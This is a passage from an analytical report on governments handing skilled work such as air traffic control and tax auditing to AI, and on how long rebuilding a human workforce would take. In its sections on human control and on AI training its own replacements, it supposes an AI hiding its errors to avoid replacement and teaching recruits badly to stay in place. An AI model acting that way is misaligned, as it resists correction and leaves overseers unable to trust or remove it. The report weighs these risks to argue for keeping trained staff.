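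Studies of people at work are somewhat more encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer support staff who received suggested replies from an AI system. With the system, staff resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and newer staff improved the most. During outages, staff who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.

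An agency should therefore test trainees without AI help before calling them fully proficient. Otherwise it could overstate its progress, as the FAA did in the 1980s by counting partly trained "operational controllers". Trainees who depend on AI may restore the agency's output, but they cannot take over if the AI fails, and they may not be able to teach anyone else.

### Could AI remove the trainer constraint?

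In the optimistic case, a capable AI could give every recruit a patient expert teacher and unlimited realistic practice. It could play the pilots in an air traffic simulation, or invent a company's accounts and answer a trainee auditor's questions about them. The number of recruits an agency could train would then depend on computing power rather than on how many skilled staff it had left.

The Digital Tutor provides some support for this. After four weeks with it, sailors scored higher on a knowledge test than the Navy's own instructors. The people supervising a class therefore did not need to know more than the software taught. They kept order, taught sailors to handle the hardware and introduced them to life in the Navy. But a human expert often came to the last study hall of the week to answer the hardest questions.

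AI could shorten rebuilding substantially. If it halved the three-year training time in the last section's example and let each worker supervise two trainees instead of one, the agency would reach its target in about 3 years instead of 11.6.

But the FAA would then have to start far more trainees, 6,800 immediately and about 10,800 more 18 months later. It hired 2,235 in fiscal 2026, and just over 8,700 in 1982 and 1983 combined. In fiscal 2024 it hired about 13 percent of its applicants, and at that rate it would need roughly 140,000 applicants. That many might well apply, since the government gave its controller aptitude test over 400,000 times after the 1981 strike. The FAA would still have to vet them, so recruitment would probably replace teaching as the main limit.

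### Which stages would stay slow?

AI can sort applications and check forms, but the longest delays in vetting come from medical and security questions that a person has to investigate. The FAA has already shortened its hiring process just by reorganizing it.

Supervised live work is harder to shorten because an instructor has to notice a trainee's serious mistake in time and take over, whereas in a simulator the trainee can start again. The FAA does not let its contract teachers do this with real aircraft, because they are not FAA employees and are out of date on how the facility works. An AI instructor would face the same objection. The agency could change its rules, but it would first need good evidence that the AI could take over safely.

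Legal responsibility raises a similar problem in tax auditing. An official must be able to defend a decision to the taxpayer and on appeal, and appeals can take a long time. Recruits could get feedback much sooner by practicing on closed cases and seeing how they ended. But they would be learning from earlier auditors' decisions, including mistakes that nobody found.

Simulators can let trainees practice for rare events, as Sherlock did, but only if someone knows what to simulate. An instructor can program a severe storm or a radar failure, but not a problem like the missing impurity in Fogbank, which nobody knew mattered. Keeping a simulator of a particular airport accurate also takes people who know that airport.

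Better simulators can't shorten delays caused by a lack of time for training, as when short-staffed facilities use trainees to handle air traffic. In 2019 the FAA started a National Training Initiative that sets how many hours of training each trainee should get per week. It lapsed during the pandemic, but the agency has since revived it and removed some managers who were not giving training enough priority.

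### Building the tutor before the experts leave

The Digital Tutor's one poor result was in the security exercise, where its graduates did worse than experienced technicians. The Navy had recalled the project's main security expert soon after the human-taught course began, and the replacements knew less about both security and tutoring. Much of the security teaching became lectures, and this weakness carried over into the software. IDA thinks this may explain the result. An agency that expects to build a tutor after losing its staff could have the same problem.

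An agency could now build an AI tutor from a model already trained on the published rules and textbooks, which would help most in a field like tax law. To cover the unwritten parts of the job, the agency would need to record skilled staff at work, ask them to explain difficult cases, and have them correct the tutor's mistakes. Recruits could then use the tutor while those experts were still there to test whether the recruits had learned the right things.

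## What follows if AI runs a public function and no trained humans remain?

If AI took over air traffic control and the government later wanted people to do the work again, rebuilding the workforce could take from about 3 years to more than 30, depending mostly on who was left to teach. Until then, the government would have to keep using the system it wanted to remove, find another AI it trusted, or ground many flights.

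As of December 2026, no government is known to have handed a skilled function over to AI without keeping any trained staff, but some have announced plans that would move toward this.

### How much work has AI taken over?

AI assists people when they still make the decisions and could carry on without it, and replaces them when nobody does the work any more. Many uses fall in between, with officials approving decisions that software has prepared. Those officials still have jobs but may get little practice at the work.

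In American air traffic control, AI only assists. In June 2026 the government chose a company to supply software that predicts congestion and adjusts schedules and routes before aircraft depart, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). FLYING reports that controllers will remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI that gives controllers information (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026).

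US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that, where the stage of development was known, nearly 60 percent were pilots or had not started. The uses that come closest to replacing staff are the 445 in which AI was the main basis for an outcome. More than 85 percent of those in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks.

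Some AI systems already run without a person checking each step. Konkel (2026) reports in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that the agency, which supplies the US armed forces, had nearly 200 AI agents working autonomously by September 2026. But the number of agents is a poor measure of how much skilled work they do.

The United Arab Emirates set a much more ambitious target in April 2026, when it announced that half of its government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of actions on its own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. According to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026), the country also plans to train 80,000 federal employees in AI. The training should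 help employees use the systems, but it won't necessarily preserve their ability to work without AI.

The Dutch plan is closer to replacement. In October 2026 the government said it would cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 percent of the total. Some ministries and agencies would lose up to 60 percent of their jobs, while the police and defence are exempt. The cabinet will not present its AI plans until early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026), so it has announced the cuts before explaining how AI will do the work. The cuts may not last. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) noted that the government had hired more people after earlier cuts. France is giving all its public employees an AI assistant but says it will not accept AI that replaces them.

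### How could a workforce disappear without dismissals?

An agency could lose its workforce just by no longer hiring beginners. AI is likely to take over the simpler cases first, which are the ones recruits learn on. Experienced staff would still handle the difficult cases and check the AI's work, but nobody would gain the experience to replace them.

The table shows how this might look if the FAA stopped recruiting and controllers left only at 56. It starts with 13,200 controllers whose ages are spread evenly between 26 and 56. The last column uses the formula and inputs from the earlier example.

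| Years since hiring stopped | Controllers left | Estimated time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,800 | 3–4 years |
| 20 | 4,400 | About 9 years |
| 27 | 1,320 | About 20 years |
| 30 | None | No answer without outside teachers |

For the first ten years, the agency would save money and could still recover fairly quickly. The later estimates are too optimistic because the remaining controllers would be close to retirement and have less time to teach. After 20 years, all of them would be 46 or over.

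Losing controllers this way would also leave almost no one to call back, because those who retire at 56 cannot return to directing traffic. A mass dismissal would leave some younger people who could.

Students may leave a field sooner than its workers do. Undergraduate enrollment in American computing programs fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, these programs lost 18 percent of their undergraduates and 27 percent of their graduate students, although overall undergraduate enrollment rose slightly. Reporters blame AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, but enrollment figures alone don't show why students chose other subjects. The loss may not be permanent, since the number of nuclear engineering degrees recovered once utilities planned to build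 reactors again.

An agency might also hire more beginners because of AI. The newest customer support staff gained most from AI suggestions, so AI could make recruits useful earlier. The FAA hired a record number of trainees in 2026. Entry-level posts are most at risk where an agency is cutting its budget and AI can do a recruit's work without help.

Budget cuts can also reduce supervision of the AI. Rudolf Rojas, a technology manager at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let AI agents run alone only with minimal access to systems and continuous monitoring, but an adviser at the customs agency wanted to keep people involved.

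### Do people who work with AI keep their skills?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centers that had begun using such a system. They compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after.

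*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* explains that higher detection rates reduce later cancers and deaths, so a fall of that size matters to patients.

The study covered 1,443 examinations, and the plausible size of the fall ranged widely, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It had no comparison group, so the fall may have come from a different mix of patients or some other change in the second period. The review found no other study that directly measured doctors' skills after they had used AI, so this result is an early warning of an effect that is not yet established.

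If the effect is real, it appeared within months, in people who were still doing the examination regularly. An agency therefore can't assume that the people supervising its AI have kept the skills to do the work themselves. They would need to do some of the work without AI, and the agency would need to test them without it.

### How long would it take to start again?

Suppose AI directs all or nearly all American air traffic, and the government decides it wants 13,200 human controllers again. The table gives estimates of how long rebuilding the workforce would take from four starting points.

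| Starting point | People ready in the first year | Estimated time to 13,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Retained cadre of 10 percent | About 1,300 | 5–20 years |
| Reserve of controllers who all left five years ago | Up to 4,900 | 3–10 years |
| Records and a trusted AI teacher | None | 7–22 years |
| Records only | None | 30–55 years |

These are rough estimates, and they assume that traffic and equipment stay much as they are today.

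The 20-year estimate for the cadre comes from the formula with ordinary training. The 5-year estimate assumes that AI tutors and simulators halve the training time and let each controller supervise two trainees instead of one. In late 1981, perhaps 8,500 people handled roughly 78 percent of normal flights. At the same workload per person, 1,300 controllers could handle about 12 percent. That would be enough for emergency flights and some essential travel, and would give recruits real traffic to learn on.

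Keeping such a cadre would be fairly cheap. Salaries would total about $195 million a year at $148,000 each, the pay figure in the title of John's article on the controller shortage. By comparison, Ryan reports that the first phase of the FAA's equipment modernization will cost about $16 billion. The cadre would also have to direct real aircraft without AI, perhaps in one region, where passengers might face more delays.

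A reserve can be a better starting point than a small cadre because it is larger. By the earlier estimate, about 37 percent of the controllers could still return and requalify after five years, but fewer than 10 percent could after about 15 years. The first to return would also have no working controllers to supervise them.

A trusted AI teacher could train the first class without human experts if the FAA also let it supervise trainees directing real aircraft. The lower estimate assumes that the AI teacher halves the training time and that the FAA hires about 4,350 people a year, as it did in 1982 and 1983. The upper estimate assumes three years of training and an academy that takes 1,800 people a year. Both estimates assume that 60 percent of trainees qualify.

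No country has tried to rebuild air traffic control from records alone, so the estimate for that case is close to a guess. Nuclear builders took 8 to 17 years to get a first acceptable result after a long gap. Adding the model's time for growing from 1 percent of the target gives a total of roughly 30 to 55 years. That may be too long, since the nuclear builders had to construct plants as well as recover skills, and pilots would still know their side of the exchanges with controllers. Foreign teachers, on whom the Congo and Cambodia relied, could shorten the time a great deal if other countries still had controllers to lend.

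### Why would slow rebuilding weaken human control?

President Reagan could dismiss the striking air traffic controllers in 1981 because supervisors, military controllers and the staff who stayed could do enough of the strikers' work. If no one had been able to fill in, the dismissals would have closed most of the country's airspace, and the government would probably have had to negotiate.

A government that depended on one AI system would be in that weaker position. Officials might discover that the system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its operators did not intend. For example, it might favor one airline or hide its errors to avoid being replaced. Switching it off would stop the damage but also the service, and people would need years to take over. Officials might reasonably tolerate the fault while they looked for a repair, even if they would have removed the system at once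 had trained staff been available.

This would also weaken deterrence, because the threat of removal would have less effect on the behavior of a system that could predict the officials' choice. Even if an AI did not respond to threats, the government would have lost a practical way to stop it.

The same applies to companies that supply the AI. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of the fully operational federal AI uses for which agencies reported who developed them. If no official could do the work, a supplier could raise its price or resist an inspection with little risk of losing the contract.

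The loss of staff would also make faults harder to find. A controller can notice that a route makes no sense, or an auditor that a certain kind of company is never selected for audit. Without such people, the agency would learn of faults only from complaints, accidents or other software.

This is a narrower version of an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). The paper argues that governments and economies have served people's interests partly because they need people to take part in them. As AI replaces human labor and decisions, people could gradually lose this influence, even without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. The paper argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses the ability to direct its own future.

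Kasirzadeh (2025) describes a related process in which AI gradually weakens economic and political systems, making them more likely to collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

The argument about rebuilding times assumes only that AI works well enough, for long enough, that trained people leave and nobody replaces them. If the AI failed often in its first ten years, the agency would have a good reason to keep its staff. A very reliable system is therefore more likely to leave a government without a human alternative, although the government may also be less likely to need one.

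### Could another AI take over instead?

An agency whose AI system failed could often switch to another one. If a second system were ready, the switch might take hours, and the time needed to train people would hardly matter. This is the best objection to the argument about control, and it is probably right for many ordinary failures. A government could make switching easier by paying for two systems from different companies and giving each some of the work.

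An AI system brought in to replace a faulty one may have the same fault, because developers often train AI systems on similar data with similar methods. If one system had run tax audits for 15 years, most of the recent audit records would be of its own decisions, and a replacement trained on them could learn its mistakes.

Suppose, as an illustration, that any AI system has a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, an invented figure. If faults arise independently, the replacement for a faulty system also has a 5 percent chance of one. If half of all faults come from something the two systems share, such as their training data, the replacement's chance is just over 50 percent.

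An agency could look for faults by running a second AI on the same cases and examining where the two systems disagree. This method misses faults that lead both systems to make the same mistake. Someone also has to judge which system is right when they disagree, so keeping even a few trained staff would make a second AI much more useful.

### Would AI leave better records than people did?

An AI system would probably leave a better record of the work than human staff do. It can log every input it receives and every decision it makes, and engineers can keep a copy and run it on invented cases, which they can't do with a retired controller. Better logs might have saved the Fogbank team some time, if the old plant's instruments had measured the impurity that turned out to matter.

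But even a complete record of decisions does not fully explain them. Brookings notes that officials can trace an ordinary database query step by step, while the reasons for an AI's suggestion may be harder to explain or reproduce. An AI may also do the job in a way that people cannot copy, for example by tracking hundreds of aircraft at once. Its logs would then be of little use for working out how a person should do the work, even if they showed clearly what happened.

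### Could people run a simpler service?

A simpler service would help most in the first few years. The FAA cut traffic after the 1981 strike, and a government taking over from AI could cut it much further. It could also use fixed routes and wider gaps between aircraft, which might make the job quicker to learn. In the model, halving the number of controllers needed saves about six years when people learn on the job.

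By the time no trained humans remain, the public might depend on a level of service that people were never able to provide. The FAA expects its new planning software to increase airspace capacity. If AI later allowed twice as many flights, returning to today's level would mean canceling half of them, and handling the rest would still require a full human workforce.

Tax agencies and benefit offices could have a similar problem, because AI also makes it easier for people to send them requests. A study by Chris Schmitz and colleagues, described in The Straits Times, found 84 cases in 11 countries of AI causing a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests to government. An office that switched off its own AI would still receive the requests that people had used AI to write. It could charge fees to reduce the number of requests, but the researchers warn that fees could shut out people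 with genuine claims.

### What if the AI trained its own replacements?

The Navy's Digital Tutor suggests that software can teach some technical skills very well, and a modern AI could teach far more. An agency that used AI to train people while everything was working might never face the longest rebuilding times in the table.

Having the AI train new staff would be much riskier if the agency started only after losing trust in it. A misaligned AI that had a reason to stay in place might teach its replacements badly, in ways that beginners would not notice. Even an AI with no such aim could pass on its own errors. The agency could use a different AI as the teacher, but it would have to rule out faults shared by both systems without any human experts.

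The risk of having an AI train new staff depends on whether the agency can check their work without relying on the AI. An air traffic control agency can use radar recordings to check whether a trainee keeps aircraft apart. Tax agencies rarely have such a clear test. If an AI had overlooked one kind of tax shelter for ten years, it might teach recruits to overlook it too. Comparing their audits with the agency's records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the records would have the same gap.
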